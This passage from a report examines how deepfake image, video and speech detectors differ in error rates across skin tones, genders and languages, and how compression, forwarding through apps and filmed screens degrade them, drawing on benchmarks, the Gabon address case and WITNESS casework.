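| DAG-FDD | 14.8% | 16.1% | +1.2 |
| PG-FDD | 11.0% | 7.1% | −3.8 |

Seven detectors got worse and five got better, and the average rose only from 15.1% to 16.3%. The gender gaps need the same correction. In the paper, the gender gap in accuracy grows for 11 of the 12 detectors. The gap in false-positive rates, however, shrinks for nine and grows for three (F3Net, SRM and UnivFD).

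UnivFD had the smallest skin-tone gap on AI-Face but by far the worst result here, wrongly flagging almost a third of the real faces as fake. A detector can therefore have similar error rates across skin tones on one dataset and still fail badly on another.

This test is the closest the benchmark comes to testing detectors on new populations, but it can't show how they performed on each one because Lin and colleagues break the results down only by gender. A detector that flags 7% of faces overall could be flagging 3% of the Americans and 15% of the Indonesians. It's also impossible to tell whether a change in results came from the people or from their cameras. And since the test contains no fakes, a detector could do well by rarely flagging anything.

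Results were less encouraging in tests with both real and fake faces. On DF-Platter, a deepfake dataset made from YouTube videos, the detectors' AUCs fell to between 66% and 85%.

### Training for equal error rates

DAW-FDD, DAG-FDD and PG-FDD all modify how Xception is trained. DAW-FDD uses demographic labels to give extra weight to the groups on which the detector is doing worst. DAG-FDD doesn't use demographic labels and concentrates on the images with the largest errors. PG-FDD tries to separate the features that reveal who someone is from those that reveal a fake, and adds a penalty for unequal treatment of groups.

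On AI-Face, DAG-FDD and PG-FDD reduced Xception's gap from 8.8 points to about 6.5, but DAW-FDD increased it to 14.1. But in a comparison by Ding and colleagues on FaceForensics++, DAW-FDD reduced a measure of racial differences in false positives from 19.8 to 5.4, slightly better than DAG-FDD and much better than PG-FDD, which scored 11.1. A method that works on one dataset with one definition of the groups may therefore fail on another.

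Lu and colleagues tested whether the benefits carry over to new datasets. They trained detectors on FaceForensics++, set each threshold to catch 90% of its fakes, and kept that threshold for three other datasets. Their own method, FairReL, leaves most of a pretrained image model unchanged and penalises differences between groups in the small part that training does change. It also penalises differences in the coarse visual patterns where they found skin tone and lighting to be most visible. These are the equalized-odds gaps across six groups defined by gender and race, in percentage points:

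| Detector | Celeb-DF | DFD | DFDC (Facebook's contest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 16.8 | 18.1 | 37.2 |
| PG-FDD | 9.1 | 10.3 | 34.0 |
| FairReL | 7.0 | 9.0 | 30.0 |

Fairness training narrowed the gap on all three datasets, but the remaining 30-point gap on the contest data is still large. FairReL's AUC on that data was only 66%, so it was also a poor detector overall.

### Intersectional Invariant Learning

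The most impressive result on AI-Face comes from Ezeakunne and colleagues, whose method reduces the skin-tone gap to 0.73 points. They also start from Xception, and divide people into six groups by gender and skin tone. The method works like this:

1. Draw training images so that all six groups appear about equally often. Otherwise medium-toned women, with about 485,000 images, would swamp light-skinned men, with about 4,600.
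2. Train the detector for one pass in the ordinary way, but add penalties for differences between groups in the average score. One penalty uses all images, and another uses only real ones, so it acts directly on false positives.
3. For each new batch of images, hold the detector fixed and search for a way of sorting the six groups into sets that makes the detector's errors differ as much as possible from set to set. Groups that suffer from the same problem can end up together.
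4. Update the detector to reduce its ordinary errors, the two penalties from step 2 and an "invariance" penalty based on those sets. Then return to step 3 with the next batch.

The invariance penalty needs some explanation. Imagine a dial that multiplies the detector's raw output for one set of groups by a number *w*. At *w* = 1 the dial changes nothing. If turning it slightly would reduce the errors for that set, the detector is too confident or not confident enough about those people, perhaps because it relies on a clue, such as skin texture, that means something different for them. The penalty is

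0.07 × sum over the sets of (slope of the set's error at *w* = 1)²

It is zero only if no set would benefit from turning its dial. This pushes the detector towards clues that work equally well for everyone.

A smaller experiment, with 50,000 training images, shows what each part contributes. Ordinary training gave a skin-tone gap of 6.6 points, and balanced sampling reduced it to 5.6. Adding the penalties on scores without the invariance penalty made the detector label every image fake. Adding the invariance penalty as well reduced the gap to 2.0 points. Using the six groups as they were, instead of searching for the worst sets, gave a gap of 3.4 points.

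In the full run, the false-positive rate fell to 2.4% overall and to no more than 3.4% for any of the six groups. Much of the narrowing in the gap comes from this general improvement, because a detector that rarely flags real faces can't have a large gap in false positives. The highest group rate was still almost twice the lowest, compared with 2.3 times for PG-FDD. But a person's risk of being falsely accused depends on the absolute rate, which fell a great deal for every group.

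The method may not deserve all the credit. Ezeakunne and colleagues say they compare it with all the detectors in the AI-Face benchmark, but they leave out ViT-B/16 and UnivFD, which had the smallest gap. They also leave out an experiment in the AI-Face appendix, in which Lin and colleagues trained a small network on the outputs of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, without changing CLIP itself. This detector had no fairness features, but its skin-tone gap was about 0.5 points and its false-positive rate was 1.2%, half that of the new method. (The appendix table seems to have the skin-tone and gender columns swapped, but the gap is about the same in both.)

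Ezeakunne and colleagues also seem to have used test-set results to choose the best of their 15 training checkpoints. This inflates the reported result, though probably not by much, since the next checkpoint was nearly as good.

The detector's internal features still contain information about skin tone. A simple classifier trained to guess a person's group from those features was right 41% of the time, compared with 17% for always guessing the largest group and 22% for a classifier using PG-FDD's features. The detector's training only discourages it from using this information in ways that produce unequal errors, which it could still do on unfamiliar images.

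Ezeakunne and colleagues report separate results for four datasets, but AI-Face includes images from all four, and they acknowledge that this isn't a test of "true domain transfer". Even so, the gap across the six groups was 1.5 points on the full test set but ranged from 5.6 to 24.1 points on the individual datasets. They didn't use Casual Conversations v2, so how the method would perform on the people in that dataset is unknown.

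### Adjusting the scores afterwards

Retraining a detector takes time, and users of commercial detectors usually can't do it. Brown and Russell instead leave the detector unchanged and correct its scores (post-hoc calibration). In their method, Face-Feature Tuning, a face recognition program turns each face into 512 numbers that describe its appearance. A small neural network then computes a new score from these numbers and the detector's score. It learns the correction from a separate set of faces labelled real or fake, without using race or gender labels.

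The effect resembles giving people different thresholds according to what they look like. If a detector's scores are too high for faces in some region of the 512-number space, the network learns to lower them. Unlike Intersectional Invariant Learning, this requires no demographic labels, but it can only recombine the information in the score and the face description, so it can't make the detector use better clues.

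Brown and Russell tested it on OpenForensics, a collection of photographs, with 14 groups defined by gender and ethnicity. For an Xception detector, accuracy rose from 94.9% to 95.6%, and the largest difference in detection rates between groups fell from 15.4 percentage points to 14.0. But the largest difference in false-positive rates rose from 5.3 points to 6.3, although Brown and Russell state in their abstract that the approach consistently reduces such gaps. For a smaller detector, both differences fell slightly.

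They also tried setting a separate threshold for each labelled group, choosing thresholds to maximize the worst-off group's accuracy on the calibration data. For Xception, this made the gaps between groups much larger on new test images. The difference in false-positive rates rose to 18.7 points and the difference in detection rates to 42.1 points.

A harder test used a type of face manipulation absent from training. Face-Feature Tuning raised Xception's accuracy from 41% to 64%, but the sum of the two differences between groups grew from 58 points to 96. For the smaller detector, that sum fell from 107 points to 87. AUC stayed below 60% for both detectors, so there was little signal to calibrate.

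This test used new fakes. Brown and Russell didn't test the method on a new population either, and their ethnic labels came from a classifier, not from the people pictured. They note that the method needs a representative calibration set. Using it in Indonesia, for example, would first require collecting real and fake Indonesian faces, though far fewer than retraining a detector would.

### More data and processed images

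Training on more images did not consistently narrow the skin-tone gap. Lin and colleagues trained each of 12 detectors on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the AI-Face training images. All 12 had a higher AUC with the full set than with 20% of it, but the skin-tone gap narrowed for seven and widened for five. Only DAG-FDD's gap shrank at every step. EfficientNet-B4's gap was 4.4 points with 40% of the images, 14.7 with 60% and 6.8 with 80%. Lin and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

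This experiment shows only the effect of adding more images with roughly the same mix of skin tones. Each source was sampled at random, so light faces should have stayed at about 1% of the training images at every size. Adding mostly light faces was not tested and could have had a quite different effect. Changing the mix of real and fake images gave more consistent results. With the total number of images held constant, going from ten fakes per real image to ten real images per fake narrowed the skin-tone gap for nine of the 12 detectors. However, the published figures imply that Xception then missed roughly one fake in ten, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in the main test.

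The results so far are for unaltered dataset images. Lin and colleagues also altered the test images in six ways, including moderate JPEG compression, blurring, rotation and changes of brightness. Every detector became less accurate overall, but the differences between groups didn't always grow. After rotation, they shrank for UCF, UnivFD, CORE and DAW-FDD. A smaller gap in such cases is not necessarily an improvement, since a detector that fails for everyone may also have more equal error rates.

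The three detectors trained for fairness generally struggled to keep their advantage on altered images. DAW-FDD was a partial exception, as its gap changed relatively little under blurring and colour shifts. The most stable detectors overall were ViT-B/16 and UnivFD, neither of which was trained for fairness. The measure used in these comparisons adds up the differences across six groups of gender and skin tone, so it doesn't show who is wrongly flagged or, for example, how likely a detector is to wrongly flag a compressed video of a dark-skinned woman. Ezeakunne and colleagues didn't test their method on compressed or blurred images.

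## Compressed and low-quality media: the Gabon address and casework from Ghana, Cambodia and Sudan

On New Year's Day 2019 the government of Gabon released a video of President Ali Bongo Ondimba addressing the nation. He had gone into hospital in 2018, and his absence from public life had fed rumours that he was incapacitated. Many people took the video for a deepfake, and a week later members of the military attempted a coup. The video was genuine, and detectors at the time confidently classified it as real. *Practical Deepfake Detection* (Chuming, Wu and Hong, 2021) tested whether a detector would classify a degraded copy the same way, such as one a viewer with a poor internet connection might receive.

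They used Selim Seferbekov's winning entry from Facebook's contest, which scores each video between 0 (genuine) and 1 (fake). The original address scored 0.012. They then reduced its height to 240 pixels and compressed it almost as heavily as the software allows, which raised the score to 0.565, just high enough for the detector to call the video fake. They write in their abstract that the detector judged "highly corrupted variants" to be fake, but they give a score for only this one degraded copy.

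### Which kinds of damage matter

One score near the threshold proves little. But Chuming and colleagues also damaged 1,000 genuine clips of newsreaders from FaceForensics++ and 1,000 face swaps made from them. They used four treatments, alone and in combination:

- They lowered the resolution to 720, 480 or 240 pixels in height.
- They lowered the bitrate, the amount of data per second of video, to 1 or 0.5 megabits. (YouTube's range for 240-pixel video is 0.3 to 0.7.)
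- They raised the constant rate factor (CRF), a quality setting that runs from 0 (best) to 51 (worst). A higher CRF makes the software round more coarsely, like the larger steps in the earlier JPEG example.
- They applied "datamoshing", a glitch effect in which only the moving parts of the picture update, so that the image smears.

These are some of the results, with their accuracy on genuine clips converted to a false-positive rate:

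| Damage | Genuine clips wrongly flagged | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 95.5% |
| 240 pixels | 9.2% | 85.1% |
| 0.5 megabits | 10.9% | 92.7% |
| 240 pixels, 0.5 megabits | 8.7% | 87.3% |
| CRF 40 | 8.6% | 73.2% |
| CRF 50 | 3.3% | 26.2% |
| 240 pixels, CRF 50 | 31.5% | 58.6% |
| 240 pixels, CRF 50, datamoshing | 44.4% | 69.0% |

The treatment that changed the verdict on Bongo's address also made the detector flag almost a third of the genuine newsreader clips, so the address was not an isolated case. But at full resolution, the same CRF made the detector pass nearly everything as genuine, including three quarters of the fakes. Heavy compression can therefore make the same detector flag genuine videos or miss fakes, depending on what else has happened to the file.

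The degraded address may also differ from what people in Gabon would have seen. Chuming and colleagues describe lower resolution followed by a lower bitrate as natural damage, and lower resolution followed by a higher CRF and datamoshing as artificial. The copy that the detector misclassified had the first two steps of the artificial sequence. At its harshest, the natural sequence slightly reduced the number of genuine clips the detector wrongly flagged, and lowered its detection rate by eight points. If Chuming and colleagues are right, a slow connection would mainly have made the detector miss more fakes.

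Chuming and colleagues attribute the pattern to Seferbekov's use of augmentation, the common practice of altering training images at random so that a detector learns to ignore such changes. They list noise, blurring, resizing and changes of colour, brightness and contrast among the alterations for this detector. They argue that a very high CRF and datamoshing did the most harm because they resemble none of these alterations, while lower resolution and bitrate resemble some.

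This is plausible, but they didn't test it by retraining the detector with compressed video, and it doesn't fit all their numbers. Lowering the resolution to 240 pixels reduced detection by ten points, although the training included resizing. The treatments differ in severity as well as in kind. A CRF of 50 is one step from the worst setting, while 0.5 megabits per second is an ordinary rate for a small video.

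### Home videos, 95 detectors and 200 people

The Gabon experiment used one detector from 2020. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) reports tests of 95 detectors, made by training 32 designs on up to three datasets each. It also reports tests of 200 people, with 100 people assigned to each of two sets of 1,000 videos.

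The first set came from DF40, a standard benchmark that uses YouTube footage of people who mostly face the camera. The other, CharadesDF, was new. For it, a hundred people in the United States made 500 recordings of themselves at home doing everyday things such as drinking from a mug or moving around a room. The researchers then made a face-swapped version of each recording, using free software that needs no programming. Half of each set was fake, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

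| Accuracy | DF40 | CharadesDF |
|---|---|---|
| Average detector | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| Average person | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| All detectors combined | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| All viewers combined | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Detectors and viewers combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

The combined rows show the average score for each video, weighted toward the more accurate judges. Combining detectors worked very well on DF40 but poorly on the home videos, where most detectors evidently went wrong in the same way.

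Accuracy alone doesn't show whether errors were missed fakes or wrongly flagged genuine videos, but because exactly half the videos were fake, we can calculate both from the combined accuracy and F1 score. The combined detectors wrongly flagged about 19% of genuine videos on DF40 and about 63% of genuine home videos, while catching about 85% of the fake home videos. The combined viewers wrongly flagged about 5% of the genuine home videos and caught about 90% of the fakes.

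The difference in scores cannot be confidently attributed to phone cameras or compression, because the two sets differ in too many other ways. In the home videos, people turn away, cover their faces and leave the frame. The fakes in the two sets were made with different software. Many of the detectors had also trained on other clips from the two collections that supplied DF40's genuine videos. Training on similar material can raise scores considerably. A detector design called Capsule scored 88% on DF40 after training on other DF40 videos, but 56% after training on FaceForensics++. On the home videos, it scored 55% and 52% respectively.

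Postiglione and colleagues also measured 20 features of each video, including blur, brightness, noise and face size. Together, these features explained only 9% of the variation in how often detectors judged a home video correctly. Detectors were right more often when faces were larger, but blur made no clear difference. None of the 20 features measures compression directly.

The detectors may also have failed to find a face in some videos, but that would not fully explain their low accuracy. The software that located faces for these measurements found none in 221 of the home videos, compared with three videos in DF40. If every detector had performed at chance on those 221, its average accuracy on the rest would still have been only about 55%.

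The viewers had an easier task than people scrolling through a phone, because they knew they were looking for fakes and each judged only 60 videos of about half a minute. But the detectors had the same videos, so the comparison makes it hard to argue that the home videos contained too little information to identify fakes.

### Compression by platforms and messaging apps

Tests that compress the same files to different degrees can isolate the effect of compression, and their results vary a lot. In *Celeb-DF++* (2025), two levels of compression lowered detectors' average performance by 2.2% to 7.5%. *SynthForensics* (2026) tested 15 detectors on fully synthetic videos of people and found larger losses. Heavy compression reduced the average AUC from 68% to 45% on a test set with genuine videos from YouTube, but only from 69% to 61% on one with genuine videos made in a laboratory.

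Compression also reversed the ranking of the detectors. Those that did best on clean files relied on fine traces that compression destroys, while those that did worst used coarser clues that survive it. Someone who chooses a detector for forwarded videos because it won a test on clean files could therefore end up with a worse one.

Tests that compress only the fake images can hide the false positives that compression causes. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025) applied JPEG compression to synthetic images. The AUC of one detector fell as compression increased, but two others seemed to improve because they scored all the compressed images as fake. Those two would also wrongly label a genuine photograph as fake if a messaging app had compressed it.

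Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, avoided this problem by treating real and fake images alike. They put 10,000 of each through two to six rounds of sharing on a mixture of apps and social networks, including WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat and Facebook. They also printed and scanned images, or photographed them from a printout, a screen or a projection. Then they ran 17 detectors, nearly all of which they had fine-tuned on part of the same collection.

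After the trip through the apps, 14 of the 17 caught fewer fakes. Three collapsed. Freq-Net's detection rate fell by 72 points, Fusing's by 80 and SAFE's by 97. Others hardly changed, including these three:

| Detector | Fakes caught: original | After apps | After printing, projection or screen | Genuine images wrongly flagged: original | After apps | After printing, projection or screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
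| DRCT-ConvB | 93.5% | 92.8% | 64.3% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| DIRE | 89.7% | 90.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| DNF | 90.6% | 91.0% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 5.6% | 0.0% |

DIRE and DNF still worked on images sent through the apps but classified nearly every rephotographed or scanned image as genuine. A detector's performance on repeatedly forwarded images therefore doesn't predict its performance on photographs of a screen. The main risk in this test was that fakes would pass as genuine, the opposite of the error with the copy of Bongo's address.

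Audio detectors have similar problems. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) examined Opus, a format often used for internet calls and voice messages. Compression noticeably impaired the detectors even at 256 kilobits per second, which still sounds very good to a listener. Larger models trained on a wide range of speech held up better but still got worse at low MP3 bitrates.

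### Filmed screens

People also share videos by filming a television or computer screen with a phone. For example, after a deepfake of President Putin declaring martial law appeared on Russian television, a phone recording of the broadcast spread on X. The screen's pixel grid and the camera's sensor grid interfere and produce wavy bands called moiré patterns.

In *Through the Lens*, Tariq, Heo and colleagues (2025) filmed 802 videos, half of them genuine, from five deepfake datasets as they played on four screens, using two phones, with the lights on and off, which produced 12,832 recordings. The average AUC of 15 detectors fell by 9.5 points on iPhone 13 recordings and by 12 points on Samsung S22 Plus recordings. The largest single drop was 25 points. Lighting made only about one point of difference for the best detectors.

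Software that removes moiré patterns made detection worse. In a comparison using five such programs, the detectors' performance fell by an average of 10.1 points after filming alone and 14.7 points after filming and moiré removal. Tariq and colleagues think the software also removes traces of the fakery.

Further training on filmed videos raised the accuracy of a detector called MAT from 66% to 92% on recordings that the researchers had also moderately compressed. This fits Chuming and colleagues' idea that detectors work best on damage that resembles their training material.

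Tariq and colleagues also write that compression worsens the harm from filming, but their figures don't consistently support this. Two of the three detectors in that experiment scored 99% on filmed and heavily compressed videos, compared with 80% and 88% on videos that were only compressed. Filming a video shouldn't make a fake easier to recognise, so the detectors may be using some unintended difference between the real and fake videos in that test set.

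### Political deepfakes from social media

Researchers can collect files that have already circulated instead of damaging clean ones. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) used 232 images and 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, a collection of political fakes and of genuine items that people have called fake. Most come from the United States and are in English. Most of the videos are less than 720 pixels high, and X was the largest source of both videos and images.

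In the AI-Face benchmark, all 12 detector designs had AUCs above 97%. When the same designs, trained on AI-Face, were tested on the political material, their AUCs ranged from 49% to 75% for images and from 55% to 74% for videos. Part of the drop occurred because these detectors were trained to judge faces, while the database also contains memes, ordinary photo edits and scenes where the face is untouched.

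The detectors' video accuracy, mostly around 80%, is misleading because they flagged most of the genuine videos as fake. ViT-B/16, for instance, had an accuracy of 81.25% and missed 1.52% of fakes. These figures fit a test with 132 fakes and 28 genuine videos, in which it made 30 mistakes. Two were missed fakes, so it must have flagged all 28 genuine videos. The same arithmetic shows that each of the 12 detectors flagged at least 21 of the 28.

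That is a tiny sample, and a hard one, since the genuine items are in the database because someone disputed them. But the Gabon address was also a disputed genuine video, and a detector that flags three quarters or more of such videos would be useless for settling the dispute.

Some commercial tools did much better on images. When the researchers ran them in September 2025, Reality Defender and three others had AUCs of 94% to 96%, and OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model, reached 97%. All of them did worse on videos, where GPT-5 had the best AUC, 85%, and no commercial detector exceeded 78%.

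In one sentence, *Fit for Purpose?* misinterprets Hive Moderation's 66% "false acceptance rate" as a tendency to call real videos fake. The rate is the share of fakes accepted as real. The published figures imply that Hive missed 93 of 141 fakes and wrongly flagged three of 32 genuine videos.

The researchers also compressed, blurred and otherwise altered the files, and most AUCs changed by less than a tenth. They suggest that social media had already degraded the files, so a little more degradation made no difference. That may be right, but the AUC of a detector that is close to guessing also has little room to fall.

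*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), a benchmark from TrueMedia.org, uses images, video and audio that circulated in 2024. In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak report that open-source and commercial detectors both performed poorly on it, but that the open-source ones improved significantly after further training on a representative set of such fakes.

### WITNESS's casework

Shirin anlen and Zuzanna Wojciak work for WITNESS, a human rights organisation. In 2023 WITNESS set up the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which lets journalists and fact-checkers send suspicious files to media forensics specialists. *TRIED* draws on the Force's cases from March 2023 to April 2025 and on interviews with the people involved.

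In Cambodia, a leaked recording seemed to show a former prime minister ordering an assassination. Some of the tools couldn't analyse it because they didn't support Khmer, as anlen (2025), in *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*, recounts. Background noise and heavy compression confused the models further. This case combines two separate problems, because a tool that rejects a language would also reject a perfect studio recording in it. (Whether fake-speech detectors that do accept a language make more errors in it is a question for tests that compare languages.)

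Detection tools gave uncertain results on a suspected deepfake of a politician in Ghana. WITNESS attributes this partly to compression and partly to the man's darker skin. Either could be true, but the published account doesn't separate their effects. The claim about skin is also hard to check against the benchmarks. Their results conflict on the direction of the bias, and tests on altered images, such as AI-Face's, don't show how compression affects detection for people with dark skin in particular. Separating the two explanations would require running the same tools on similarly compressed videos of people with lighter skin and on a clean copy of this video.

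The best-known case from Sudan involves a walkie-talkie transmission in which military leaders seemed to order attacks on civilians. Radio audio covers a different range of frequencies from the recordings the models were trained on, and the specialists reported low confidence instead of a verdict. In another Sudanese case, a tool couldn't process the local language.

A video that supposedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine was too low in quality for detection tools to be useful. Low-quality recordings from Nigeria, Uganda and Venezuela also produced inconclusive results. Some specialists declined to analyze files of such low quality.

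In most of these failures, the detector gave no conclusive answer, whereas the experiments usually force it to choose between real and fake. An inconclusive answer is safer than a wrong one, but it leaves a journalist with nothing to publish while the file continues to spread. Detectors also raised false alarms. In a pre-election case, one wrongly flagged an audio recording of Ghana's president, and human specialists caught the mistake. In another case, cited by anlen and Wojciak, online detectors labelled as fake a genuine video of Phyo Min Thein, the former chief minister of Yangon in Myanmar.

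The cases where detection worked make it more credible that file quality explains the failures. A recording attributed to President Putin had one speaker and no background noise, so the specialists considered the results more reliable. Tools also did well on a deepfake of a former adviser to Ukraine's president, who spoke straight to the camera with clear sound. By contrast, loud music obscured a recording attributed to the president of Georgia, and overlapping voices obscured one of an Indian politician.

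Access to good tools mattered too. In Mexico, journalists ran an original photograph and a manipulated version of it through several public detectors and got conflicting results, including one that classified the original as manipulated. The Force's specialists had better tools and reached a firm conclusion. The public results alone would have made the image seem harder to judge than it was.

### The TRIED benchmark

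WITNESS used this experience to create the TRIED (Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection) benchmark. It is a checklist for developers and policymakers, not a set of test files like AI-Face, so it doesn't produce error rates. It covers six areas.

A tool should cope with the noisy and compressed files that people send, or at least warn users when it can't judge a file. It should explain its result, for instance by marking the part of an image that looks altered, because fact-checkers find a bare confidence score hard to interpret. Its price, language, and requirements for technical skill and internet connection should suit its intended users. One fact-checker considered a voice tool exclusionary because it required knowledge of Python. Developers should use varied training data and have outside teams from different regions test the tool.

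The last two areas are maintaining a tool and combining its results with other evidence. Developers should keep a tool up to date, tell users when it changes, and withdraw it once they stop maintaining it. Its results should be one part of an investigation that may also include witnesses, satellite images or other footage of the same event. For Bongo's address, investigators would therefore look for the best available copy before trusting any score.

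These requirements are sensible, and several address failures that a conventional benchmark wouldn't count, such as a tool rejecting a file. But a tool could meet many of them and still often be wrong, so a newsroom would also need false-positive and detection rates for files like its own.

### What experiments and cases can each show

The experiments and the casework are harder to combine than they seem. Chuming and colleagues compress the same clip in different ways, so any change in the score must come from the compression, but they can't tell how common such copies are. WITNESS has files that people had to judge in practice, but it has no clean copies for comparison, and each file usually has several problems at once.

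The cases also don't show how often the tools fail. WITNESS writes about the ones that illustrate a problem, so ten inconclusive results might come from 20 files or from 500. Even a full list would overstate how often tools fail in general, because fact-checkers presumably send the Force the files they couldn't settle themselves. It might still give a fair picture of how often tools fail on the cases that matter most.

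The casework is good evidence that particular failures happen, including some that laboratory researchers would be unlikely to think of, such as those involving walkie-talkie audio. The experiments make it plausible that compression contributes to these failures. Neither is evidence that detectors fail more often in Ghana than in, say, rural Ohio because of how people's files are compressed.

### Has anyone measured regional compression?

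No published test seems to have done so. It isn't clear that compression itself varies much by region, since a messaging app may well use the same settings everywhere. People's phones, connection speeds and preferred apps could differ between places, as could the number of times a file is shared before someone checks it.

For Gabon, Chuming and colleagues relied on an international ranking of broadband speeds and chose the degradations themselves. Li and colleagues come closest on messaging apps, but WhatsApp was one of eight services in their mixture, and they didn't sample files from users in particular countries. Tariq and colleagues used two expensive phones.

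*LAION-Mobile*, a large collection of phone photographs, doesn't fill the gap either. iPhones account for 68% of its photographs, and 94% of the photographs with a recorded location come from the northern hemisphere, mostly from Europe, North America and East Asia. The many false alarms on these photographs do show that the problem isn't confined to poorer countries. The recorded locations and phone models would allow a comparison between regions, although the effects of region and phone model would be hard to separate because the two overlap.

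A direct test wouldn't be very difficult. Researchers could film people in Accra on phones that are common there, make fakes from half of the recordings, and have local volunteers forward everything through the apps they normally use. Comparing detector results on the originals and the forwarded copies would show how much of any error came from the forwarding. Having volunteers in another country forward the same files would show whether the place made any difference.

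*Bridging the Gap* (2025) used a small number of uploads to estimate how social networks resize and compress videos, then imitated the process locally. Detectors trained further on the imitations did about as well as those trained on videos actually uploaded to the networks. The same approach could produce large training and test sets for a particular country without forwarding thousands of files, but someone would first have to collect a modest sample of that country's files.

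## Fake-speech detectors tested in 66 languages

In Cambodia, some tools couldn't analyse the leaked Khmer recording at all. Many fake-speech detectors accept any language, but they make more errors in some languages than in others, and the differences can be enormous. In a test covering 66 languages, most detectors caught more fakes in low-resource languages than in the others, although most people would expect detectors to work well in English and fail in languages with little training data.

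In *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) tested 11 public detectors on LRLspoof, 2,732 hours of synthetic speech in 66 languages that they made with 24 freely available speech generators. They count a language as low-resource if Common Voice, a public collection of recordings by volunteers, has less than 100 hours of people reading aloud in it. Forty-five of the 66 languages meet this definition.

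### A threshold borrowed from other data

LRLspoof contains no genuine speech, so Borodin and colleagues couldn't use it to calculate an EER or choose a threshold. They pooled six existing test collections, five in English and one in Chinese, and found each detector's EER threshold on the pooled clips. They then applied that threshold unchanged to LRLspoof, a procedure known as threshold transfer. This resembles real use, because someone who installs a detector usually has to use a threshold its developers chose on other data.

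The resulting measure is the spoof rejection rate ("spoof" is the speech researchers' word for a fake):

spoof rejection rate = fakes flagged at the transferred threshold / all fakes

This is only the detection rate at a threshold set on other data, and some of those thresholds worked poorly even on that data. The detector aasist3, which Borodin and several co-authors built, had an EER of 41% on the pooled collections, so at the threshold set there it caught 59% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 41% of the genuine speech. At the same threshold, it caught 90% of the fakes in LRLspoof, averaged across languages. Another detector, ssl_aasist, caught 83% of the fakes in the pooled collections but only 46% in LRLspoof.

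### Chechen and Catalan, Danish and Welsh

The detector nes2net caught 99.8% of the fakes in Chechen and 0.01% of those in Catalan, but language may have little to do with this gap. The Chechen fakes all came from one generator, Silero, while the Catalan ones came from two, so the comparison mixes the effect of the language with that of the generator.

Borodin and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of languages with the generator held constant. The largest differences are hardly any smaller. With fakes from a generator called Piper, aasist3's detection rate differed by 99.5 percentage points between Danish and Welsh. These are the results for six of the detectors, all on fakes from Piper:

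| Detector | Danish fakes caught | Welsh fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| aasist3 | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| df_arena_500 | 87.3% | 12.9% |
| sls | 2.9% | 83.7% |
| ssl_aasist | 5.4% | 91.7% |
| tcm_add | 7.4% | 92.7% |
| nes2net | 0.1% | 97.3% |

Two detectors caught most of the Danish fakes and few of the Welsh ones, while the other four did the reverse, so Welsh is evidently not hard for detectors in general. Someone would conclude that Welsh speakers were almost unprotected if they tested only aasist3, or that Danes were if they tested only nes2net.

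(The published figures don't agree perfectly. For ssl_aasist, the table of paired languages gives a difference of 69 points between Danish and Welsh, while the results for each language imply 86. The pairs are also the ones that Borodin and colleagues considered most illustrative, so they are not typical.)

Borodin and colleagues' conclusion that language is an independent source of error is too strong, because the Danish and Welsh fakes differed in more than language. They ran each generator with its default settings and voice for each language. Piper has fixed voices, so its Danish and Welsh fakes almost certainly imitate different people, whose original recordings may have differed in noise, microphone and quality. A detector reacting to a quirk of the Welsh voice, rather than to the language, would produce the same results.

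Some evidence suggests that changing only the voice has little effect on detection. In *SpeechFake*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on fakes in ten voices, all from one generator. Its EER was 0.06% on familiar speakers and stayed below 1% on new ones. But the detector had trained on that generator's output, which makes the task far easier, and the generator can imitate many people with a single model. To separate the effect of voice from that of language, researchers could use voice cloning to make each of a few dozen people speak both Danish and Welsh.

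### More fakes caught in low-resource languages

Borodin and colleagues write that several detectors "degrade noticeably" in low-resource languages. Their own averages point the other way. They give the average detection rate for all 66 languages and for the 45 low-resource ones, from which one can work out the average for the remaining 21:

| Detector | Fakes caught, 45 low-resource languages | Fakes caught, other 21 languages |
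|---|---|---|
| aasist3 | 93% | 84% |
| w2v2_300 | 84% | 73% |
| df_arena_1b | 74% | 66% |
| df_arena_500 | 67% | 55% |
| tcm_add | 51% | 34% |
| ssl_aasist | 50% | 36% |
| rescapsguard | 41% | 42% |
| sls | 40% | 28% |
| nes2net | 38% | 25% |
| res2tcn | 37% | 24% |
| w2v2_1b | 30% | 19% |

Ten of the 11 detectors caught more fakes in the low-resource languages, by between 8 and 17 points. The exception, rescapsguard, did about equally well in both groups. Detection was among the worst in English. Seven detectors caught less than 14% of the English fakes, and five of those seven caught more than 95% of the Chechen ones.

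The most likely explanation is that the fakes in small languages are of lower quality. The 24 generators range from eSpeak NG, which doesn't use neural networks, to recent voice-cloning systems such as XTTS and F5-TTS. Developers of the newest systems tend to start with widely spoken languages, so a small language may have only an older or simpler generator, whose speech is easier to recognise as artificial. If so, the advantage will shrink as better generators add these languages, and a detection rate measured on today's Chechen fakes would be a poor guide to how well detectors will catch next year's.

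Older generators can't explain all the differences between languages, though. With fakes from a single generator, MMS-TTS, the detector res2tcn caught only 0.2% in Dutch but about 77.7% in Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. The default voices may have differed in quality, or the detector may rate any speech in Bashkir, real or fake, as more likely to be fake.

The last possibility is worrying because the detector would then also wrongly flag genuine Bashkir speakers more often, as happened to Group B in the earlier invented example. LRLspoof contains no genuine speech, so it can't be used to rule this out for any language.

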